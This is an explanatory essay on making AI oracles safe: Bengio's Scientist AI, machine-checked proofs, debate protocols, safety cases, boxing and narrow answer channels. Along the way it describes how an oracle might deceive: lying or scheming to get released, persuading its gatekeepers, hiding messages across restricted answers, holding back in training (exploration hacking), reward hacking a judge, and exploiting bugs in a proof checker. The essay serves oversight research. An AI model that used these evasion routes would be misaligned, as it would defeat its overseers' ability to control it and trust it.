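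## The Scientist AI: safety from honest prediction

The delegation argument assumes that people already have an honest system to question. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, thinks developers could build one by changing what they train a model to do. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls the proposed system the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version of it.

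They trace much of the danger in today's models to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on whoever grades them, which can encourage flattery. The Scientist AI would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it, and its training would not depend on what its answers lead people to do.

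### Separating claims from facts

The first step is to relabel the training data. Ordinary text mixes truths with errors, jokes and lies, and a model trained to continue it learns to produce all of them. LawZero would turn almost every sentence into a "communication act", a record that a particular source made a statement at a particular time and place. For example, the false sentence "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would become a true record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025.

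A much smaller set of statements would appear in a factual form, roughly "X is true". The designers reserve this form for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. A published scientific theory usually counts as a communication act, because it is something scientists wrote.

The two forms also let people choose between asking what a doctor would say about a drug, which gets a prediction of the doctor's words, and asking in the factual form whether the drug works. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the Scientist AI would mostly learn more about the people making it.

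### Training a model to explain

Very little of the data on psychology, history or politics would be in the factual form, so a model might never learn what the form means in those subjects. The designers address this by treating the truth of a claim as a possible hidden cause of the claim. Whenever a source states X, the model is trained to assign a probability to "X is true" as a reason for the statement, and to other possible reasons, such as that the author was mistaken or wanted to sell something. The model never learns for certain which reasons apply.

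The right probability is the Bayesian posterior, which is how likely a statement is once all the evidence has been taken into account:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities the model should start from before it has any data. The designers want a broad prior that favours theories with short descriptions.

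Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new drug lowers blood pressure, and two hospitals independently report that it does. If each hospital would report success 80% of the time when the drug works and 20% when it doesn't, the posterior probability that it works is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. But if both reports come from a manufacturer that would have published them whether or not the drug worked, they are not evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. A model that imitates text might learn to write "the drug works" in either case.

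Nobody can calculate the posterior for every statement people could write, so a neural network called the predictor approximates it. Training minimises a score that reaches zero only when the predictor gives the exact posterior for every question.

A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements about hidden causes that might affect the answer. In the drug example, it might propose that the manufacturer secretly wrote both reports. If the predictor assigns this a 30% probability, its answer becomes 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 94%, or about 81%. For harder questions, the system samples several sets of such statements and averages the results. Users can read the statements as an explanation of the answer. The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it only proposes statements and the predictor estimates how likely they are.

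In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the verified facts mainly serve to teach the model the factual form. Even theorems can help with questions about psychology, as long as the model learns to distinguish "this is so" from "someone said this". Proofs and program outputs are easy to collect in large numbers. If the distinction carries over poorly to other subjects, Bengio expects the model to give uncertain answers too often. That would make it less useful, but confident answers based on a misinterpretation of the question would be much worse.

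### What "honest" means here

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers should depend on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory it can represent, and never on the answers' possible effects.

An honest predictor can still be wrong, as in the usual sense of honesty. But here its predictions are judged against an ideal calculation, the posterior, rather than against what the network represents internally. Suppose a network has computed that a bridge will collapse but gives the collapse a probability of 50%. In the usual sense the network is concealing something, whereas by the standard of Bengio and colleagues it is approximating the posterior poorly. They accept that their guarantees do not rule out hidden knowledge of this kind.

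Developers must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers if those answers are to stay non-strategic. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier work on oracles had assumed developers would reward accurate predictions about the future. An oracle trained this way could gain by lying now if the lie persuaded people to give it more computers. It could also gain by starting a war, since a world without people would be easier to predict. The Scientist AI would train only on a fixed set of past records.

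The rule also covers less obvious kinds of selection. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a predictor and keeps the one whose forecasts turn out best. That version may have won because its forecasts influenced events. Under the rule, the developer would have to choose between versions using the fixed data alone, though records of what happened could go into the dataset for a later model. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, just as a climate model can forecast the effects of a policy without preferring any of them. (Answers that change what they predict need further treatment.)

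The paper calls the formal version of this rule consequence invariance. If two futures are interchangeable given the past and the prior, swapping them should not affect training. In one example, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's announced probability affects which way it goes. A predictor that treats the two directions alike can't steer the counter to +5, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. But it could steer the counter to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal rule is difficult to check from a system's answers.

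### Turning uncertain questions into true-or-false ones

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not confidently lie. He suggested thinking of the predictor as sorting statements into "true", "false" and "unknown", depending on whether it assigns them a probability close to 1, close to 0 or in between.

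Training would include examples that are certainly true or false, most of which people can deduce from other facts. A very capable predictor might learn from these to label everything it could deduce, or only what people could deduce. In the second case, it would answer "unknown" to some questions it could have settled. But neither way of generalising would lead it to label a falsehood "true". People could therefore rely on its confident answers, but they would learn little when it answered "unknown".

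Most important questions don't have answers that are certain in this way. For example, nobody can deduce whether a new drug will injure a patient next year. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead, as in "Is the probability of injury between 0.90 and 0.95?" The data and the prior determine the posterior probability exactly, so this question has a yes-or-no answer, even if working it out would take an enormous amount of computation.

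This also separates two kinds of uncertainty. A predictor should give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and be almost certain that 50% is the right figure. It might also give an unproved conjecture a 50% chance of being true because it hasn't worked out the answer, but it should then be much less sure of the figure.

Any conclusion about the posterior needs a margin for the predictor's errors. If the predictor's probabilities are almost always within 0.01 of the posterior, an answer between 0.91 and 0.94 is good evidence that the posterior lies between 0.90 and 0.95. For a safety decision, people could ask the predictor whether the probability of serious harm is below 1%, and go ahead only if it confidently answers yes.

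The formal version of "will not confidently lie" concerns how often the predictor is much more confident than the posterior justifies, such as when it assigns a statement a probability above 95% and the posterior is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that these failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the predictor gets ever closer to the posterior on the questions people ask, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The result is also only about how often failures occur across all questions, so it offers no assurance about the single question that matters most to the users of a Pivotal Tool.

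### A partial answer to ELK

Relabelling the data would fix the mistaken label that favoured the human simulator in ARC's vault example. If the labeller had marked the glass copy "safe", the new data would record that the labeller called the diamond safe, which is true. A predictor that had detected the swap could explain this record and still give "the diamond is safe" a low probability.

But a human simulator can also appear when every label is right. Suppose the network comes to treat "X is true" as meaning "a careful, well-informed person would conclude X". The two meanings agree on every measurement and proof that people have checked, so we can't use the verified facts to tell them apart. After Bengio's 2025 talk, someone asked him which part of the plan might be hardest, and he named this risk that meanings could drift. He had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out.

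The main argument is that the right meaning of a word should explain all its uses together better than a wrong meaning, which might fit only some of them. The same words appear in places as different as translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by people with opposing motives. Bengio and colleagues also expect facts to explain more than opinions do. For example, one fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of chemists have written about it.

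This is convincing for questions on which people make different mistakes, because the truth is then often the simplest explanation of what their statements have in common. It is less convincing if everyone would make the same mistake, because a variable for what people believe then predicts their writing at least as well as a variable for what is true. ELK is about these cases. The paper proposes testing whether answers stay the same when the wording or language of a question changes. Those tests would detect a predictor that answers inconsistently, but a consistent human simulator could pass them.

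The Explainer offers some further protection because it must state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor must evaluate each one. However, this would not reveal knowledge that the network never expresses in words, and the paper says it has not fully solved ELK.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Real training never reaches the ideal posterior, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce an imperfect predictor that is also dangerous. People specify a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and install a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how releasing an answer would change the chance of that event. If the log-odds of harm, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), would rise by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer, the guardrail blocks the answer. For instance, if an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%,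 the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, and a guardrail set at 0.5 would block it.

A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than an agreed limit even with the guardrail in place. The paper uses two quantities to bound the chance of getting a dangerous predictor. To define them, it sorts predictors into narrow bands by training score, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior.

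- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' internal numbers are random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

The theorem is then:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common. The chance of getting one is then at most 1,000 × 0.000000001, or one in a million. This bound holds whichever bands training favours, because the one-in-a-billion limit applies to every band. If the factor of 1,000, C_bad, were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which is no restriction on a probability.

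Bengio uses Go to show why R_shell should be tiny. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Steering people into a catastrophe would also take a long series of well-chosen answers. In a similar example in the 2026 paper, a chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 crucial replies to each. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

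The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and real errors often have a common cause. A single mistaken belief, such as "flattery never harms anyone", might lead a predictor to misjudge all 10,000 replies.

Go also shows why the rarity of harmful predictors is not enough for safety. Programs now play far better than any human because training rewards winning, which leads it to strategies that chance would never find. Training can likewise overcome a tiny R_shell if C_bad is large enough. The safety argument therefore relies heavily on the rule against rewarding effects, since without such a reward training does not directly favour harmful predictors.

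### The assumptions that carry the weight

The theorem is simple arithmetic. Whether it is reassuring depends on the sizes of R_shell and C_bad, neither of which anyone can calculate directly. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the estimate right.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could not do, and that such a network could do little harm. But a useful predictor needs a level of accuracy that random networks almost never reach. The risk depends on how many predictors at that level are dangerous, and the harmlessness of typical random networks is weak evidence about that.

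The assumption about C_bad could fail if training produced an inner optimiser, a goal-directed process inside the network. It might develop because planning helps the network make good predictions, and then distort a few answers about safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that its goals would either show up in the Explainer's statements or require a sustained pattern of errors, which training penalises. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so the process would have to coordinate those errors without a record of its earlier answers.

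The penalty could be very small, though. If 100 wrong answers decided the outcome and training gave equal weight to a billion questions, those answers would account for only a ten-millionth of the score. The paper therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about safety. Even then, according to its appendix, dangerous predictors might not be rare if harmful errors barely affect the score.

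A simpler result does not need the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is safe if the posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. This result does not depend on what training finds along the way, but real training has to stop at some point, which may be before the predictor is close enough to the posterior.

Both results need that last condition, which is not guaranteed. Suppose the system releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. If the effects add up, the total rise is 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. The guardrail also depends on silence being safe, which it would not be if a doctor needed an answer about an overdose within minutes.

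People must also decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition in ordinary language is enough, because an honest predictor would consider several readings of it and the guardrail could err on the side of caution.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no tradeoff between accuracy and safety, since moving closer to the posterior improves both. That may be true of the predictor, but the whole system still has a tradeoff because a stricter guardrail will withhold more useful answers.

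The argument covers only danger from the predictor's own hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, the safety of agents built on one, or interactions between predictors. It also depends on nobody having chosen the data or the prior to steer the result. Finally, it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which is a serious gap for a Pivotal Tool.

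### Whether it can arrive in time

LawZero has not reported a working prototype. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components. LawZero's *Research* page lists papers on the design and an experiment testing whether existing language models can detect noise added to their activations, but it lists no results from a Scientist AI.

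Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new data and objective. This would be cheaper and produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply, because the model would already have learned to imitate people.

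In LawZero's early work, most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little extra training, whatever the data. This drop makes it harder to tell whether LawZero's training has reduced a model's real abilities. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

Another worry is that a system that only studies past records will fall behind one that can run its own experiments. Bengio replies that the records can include the results of other agents' actions, and that a good predictor can estimate which experiment would be most informative, leaving people or separate software to run it. He even expects the Scientist AI to reason better than current models, although no experiment has tested this yet.

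Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, also reports the criticism that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more, while the leading companies were together spending hundreds of billions. Bengio hopes to save time by reusing existing network designs and most of the same raw data, and by releasing an imperfect version early. He accepts that LawZero could not pay for a full-scale model, and hopes a successful small one would persuade companies or governments to fund it. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he also calls for a slowdown in AI development, which would give LawZero more time to find out whether the design works.

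## Checking answers instead of trusting them

Nobody has yet built an oracle that is guaranteed to be honest, but people can use some answers without that guarantee. If a habitual liar says that a certain key opens a door, anyone can find out by trying the key. *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, advises people to prefer answers that they can check, reverse and understand. If an oracle proposes a new bus timetable, for example, planners can compare the predicted waiting times with the real ones, go back to the old timetable if the new one fails, and read the reasons for each change.

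In 2026, AI systems answered some questions whose answers had been extremely hard to find but that outsiders could check quickly. An oracle plan that could rely entirely on such questions would not need the AI to be honest.

### Proofs from a source nobody has to trust

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

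The research had taken about six weeks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT then ran two independently written checkers, which accepted the proof in about 28 and 3 minutes. The checkers would have rejected a false step whether Claude had made an honest mistake or was trying to deceive someone.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a similar case. The hypothesis held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm on 16 October and that the company checked the proof in Lean the next day.

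Some answers are easy to check without a formal proof. Suppose an encryption standard relies on a 160-bit number that its designers never explained, and some people suspect a backdoor. An oracle might answer that the number came from a certain random number generator with a certain starting value. Anyone could run the generator from that value and compare the result. A wrong explanation would have almost no chance of producing the right number.

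### What people still have to trust

A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement. People had settled on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it for Mathlib. Sutherland confirmed that the proof establishes Mathlib's version and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume what it is supposed to prove.

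The other refutation shows that the claim a computer checks can differ from the one people read. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the written paper. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean check doesn't confirm the exact bound in the paper.

People must also trust the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that Lean accepted. Kumar produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to a postmortem that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (2026),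 the bug could get past even comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

AI now helps find such bugs. Lean's September release fixed three found by adversarial testing with AI. This makes checkers safer, but a dishonest oracle with the same skill could look for an unfixed bug and use it to pass off a false proof. The Lean community therefore used several checkers on the Riemann proof, including two whose designers had formally proved that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. It also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could do no harm.

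The proofs do less well on the third part of the 2012 advice, which is to prefer answers that people understand. Alpöge admits to not fully understanding some of the methods in the Riemann proof. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the computer scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would have preferred a human prover who could explain their thinking, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Not understanding a proof is mostly a disappointment in pure mathematics, but it matters more for a design that people intend to use, because a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. For example, a program that provably sorts a list of patients correctly might also send the list to a stranger.

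### From proofs to questions nobody can check in time

Most questions that people would ask an oracle cannot be answered with a formal proof. They range from questions whose answers a computer can check to questions whose answers can be checked only by waiting to see what happens.

| Kind of question | Example | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically checkable | Is this theorem true? (The oracle supplies a proof.) | Minutes or hours of computing |
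| Cheaply testable | Does this compound melt at 80 °C? | An afternoon in a laboratory |
| Expensively testable | Does this drug prevent heart attacks? | Years of trials with thousands of patients |
| Uncheckable before it is too late | Will this AI obey people once it is able to overpower them? | Giving the AI that ability |

The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver mostly needs answers that people can test, though some of the tests are expensive. A Research Assistant's questions fall in every row. It might have to prove a theorem about a training method, recommend an experiment, or judge whether a safety technique will still work on a much more capable model. The Pivotal Tool relies most on the last row. Its users could test parts of a design separately, but they could not rehearse a decisive act against rival AI projects without revealing their plan.

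The question "Is this successor AI safe?" also belongs in the last row. A Research Assistant is likely to face it because its purpose is to help a project develop more capable AI. Nobody can yet state the question in Lean, since there is no agreed formal definition of a safe AI. Ordinary tests help but cannot settle it, because a successor with dangerous goals might behave well until it had a real opportunity to pursue them.

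An oracle's claim that a successor is unsafe is easier to check than a claim that it is safe. If the oracle says "unsafe", it can supply an input that makes the successor misbehave, and people can try that input in a sealed test. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an equivalent example from logic, where an AI proves that a formula is satisfiable by providing values that satisfy it. But no single input can show that a successor is safe. If the oracle says "safe", people have to trust that it searched thoroughly and reported everything it found, unless they have another AI with a reason to expose whatever the first one missed.

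### Debate as a way to extend checking

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. They hoped the debaters would narrow their disagreement until the judge could settle it directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes the step where the code calls a software library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the code.

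In theory, debate between perfect debaters would let a judge who can only carry out quick calculations decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an astronomical amount of time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for a function computed by a circuit with *s* components, the judge has to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion components.

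Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into many subclaims so difficult that neither side can find the faulty one. The honest debater may know that the argument contains a mistake and still lose because they can't locate it.

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation* changes who has to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. To win, Alice must identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice can't do this, so Bob wins. The disadvantage is that Alice also loses with correct arguments that depend on very precise probabilities. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore requires a "stable" argument, one that small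 changes in those probabilities would not overturn. (The main theorem in an earlier version relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a simpler protocol. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it, and both sides agree that a majority would be enough. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single bad one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance would be as low as one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then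 loses.

Alice can break each paper's claim into further subclaims in the same way. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each step, he catches a lie three levels down with probability 1/4³, or one in 64. About 300 debates would then expose the lie with 99% probability, while a full check would cover 99³, or 970,299, subclaims. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks people for judgements and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

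### Whether judges actually benefit

All of these theorems assume that the judge can correctly decide the small question at the end. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested non-experts, about half of whom started with a false belief, on unfamiliar scientific topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Reading a debate raised the share who chose the correct one of two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one oracle's answer is in much the same position as the people with a single adviser.

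The improvement is real, but guessing would have scored 50%, so these judges were still wrong very often. Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its tests on code and logic puzzles, a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

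Debate may be more valuable as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. But when critiques had no length limit, the critic learned to write very long ones and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. The researchers fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, although a short critique may leave out something the judge needs.

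Even a debate that reaches the right verdict does not fully control what the judge comes to believe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which correct claims to present.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for a system close to Dai's Research Assistant. They imagine a slightly superhuman model doing AI research inside a company. One copy is an oracle that advises staff and cannot run code. Another is an agent in a sealed data centre. It might work on a question for 12 hours and send back a paper, after which staff reset everything.

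Buhl and colleagues make their detailed argument about the agent. They expect most of it to apply to the oracle too, although the argument for the oracle would also have to address persuasion, blackmail and misleading advice. They define honesty as giving correct answers, which is closer to what is usually called truthfulness. Their argument has four claims.

**Training has taught the debaters to play well.** The main threat to this claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people. One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. But Bob is a version of the same model and might be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues call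 the lack of a reliable test a major gap. Better debate protocols do not fill this gap, because a protocol determines which strategies win but not whether training will find them. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that debate research should focus on learning.

**Debaters who play well give mostly correct answers.** Buhl and colleagues compare a real debate with an imaginary one that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of each branch. The real debate follows only one branch but should reach the same result, much as one game of Go gives evidence about which player is stronger. Obfuscated arguments were the main obstacle to this. The newer protocols largely remove that obstacle for stable arguments, but nobody knows how many research questions have them.

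The imaginary debate could also reach the wrong answer. An experienced researcher may correctly judge that an experiment is not worth running but be unable to defend that judgment step by step. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss the change. Finally, judges may share a bias. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit a shared bias, as the critic that won with long critiques did with an AI judge.

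**The model stays honest after training.** To achieve this, the company would never stop training the model. Debates would evaluate every answer and action, and the company would regularly retrain the model on the results, so a model that behaves well only during training would have no later period in which to behave differently. This works only if nothing irreversible happens between a bad answer and the next update.

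**A low average error rate does not rule out disaster.** Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotaging the research would take ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming model would not spread its errors at random. It could behave perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the next, with the same average. A guarantee for each question, like the one Li and colleagues prove, would protect better than a low average, provided that training produces debaters who play as the theorem assumes.

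Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for straying from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. It argues that too many alignment cases serve to justify a finished system. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it specifies how to train the system and how to keep correcting it while it is in use.

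The argument applies only where a few mistakes are tolerable, which is a more important limit for oracle plans. A company that can survive a few flawed research papers may not survive one wrong answer about whether a successor is safe. Buhl and colleagues hope that a low-stakes assistant could do the research needed to answer that question. They also suggest checking important outputs more thoroughly, for example by accepting a paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, five independent debates would all miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But debates between copies of the same model, before judges with the same biases, are unlikely to be independent, and a flaw that neither the model nor the judges can recognise would pass all five.

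## Boxing and narrow answer channels when honesty is uncertain

When people cannot check an oracle's answer, they can still limit what a dishonest oracle could do with it. Boxing leaves the oracle a single output channel, and channel restriction limits how much it may answer, in what form and how often. Neither measure depends on the oracle being honest, but some risk remains because the channel has to open whenever someone asks a question.

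### What isolation stops

*Thinking Inside the Box* analyses several such precautions, and a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes their uses and limits. The most basic is physical isolation, in which developers put the oracle in a sealed room or a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals), give it no machinery, and perhaps surround it with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. The companion paper recommends crude barriers over clever ones because a superintelligent system might use a blinking light to hack an advanced lock, but without limbs it couldn't break down a wall.

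Physical isolation blocks every escape route that needs equipment such as a factory or a robot arm, but the oracle might still persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. The usual illustration is a series of informal role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would each receive $10 if they kept it in. Three of the five let it out. This evidence is anecdotal. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and people with $10 at stake may be less careful than staff guarding a real system.

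Developers can also limit the oracle's outputs, for example to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". This would make an attack by persuasion take much longer, but each further question gives the oracle another chance to pass on part of a hidden message. Seven such answers allow 3⁷, or 2,187, different sequences, more than the 1,001 possible values of a single probability stated to three decimal places. So a slightly wider channel can be safer if it saves enough follow-up questions.

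Resetting the oracle after each answer erases its memory, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan. But users still remember earlier answers, so if someone asks how to carry out yesterday's plan, the question reintroduces that plan to the oracle.

Developers can also place the oracle in a simulated world, running it on a virtual machine inside other virtual machines, so that if it breaks out of one layer, it may only reach the next. According to the companion paper, this is useful mainly for a highly technical oracle answering similarly technical questions. An oracle that advises on elections or epidemics needs to know a lot about the real world. Restricting what an oracle learns is the least promising of these measures, because a superintelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions alone, and people could not tell how much they had revealed.

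Isolation can also prevent several oracles from agreeing on a lie. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) bases its alignment proposal on separately boxed systems, but it does not settle how to build the boxes and acknowledges that adding more makes at least one escape more likely. If each box had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, ten boxes would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one failure.

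### Choosing from a vetted list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a perfect box and asked what an oracle could still do through its answers. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can choose any output will choose one that leads to its release.

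A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. The shortest such list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. This protects them only if the estimate is right, and they would be estimating the abilities of something much cleverer than themselves.

Suppose the list names 32 companies, and people want to know whose shares will do best next week. They wait a week, rank the companies, and give the oracle the reward

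(32 − rank of the chosen company) / 31.

The best company earns it 1 and the worst earns it 0. The episode then ends, and nothing that happens later affects the reward.

This last condition is crucial. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 2⁵ = 32 messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is one of 32 vetted messages, but together the halves can form 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages that nobody has vetted. If people can score the first half only after seeing the second, each oracle could gain by supplying half of a message that gets both oracles released.

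Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts and check one part at a time. People run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before they start the second, so the first has nothing to gain from what follows. The same rule applies to a single oracle that answers several questions.

But the 1,024 unvetted messages are still possible. With one question, the list alone protects people, whatever the oracle's goals are. From the second question on, their safety also depends on the oracle not pursuing later rewards. Longer series depend on this more, since twenty yes-or-no answers can combine in over a million ways.

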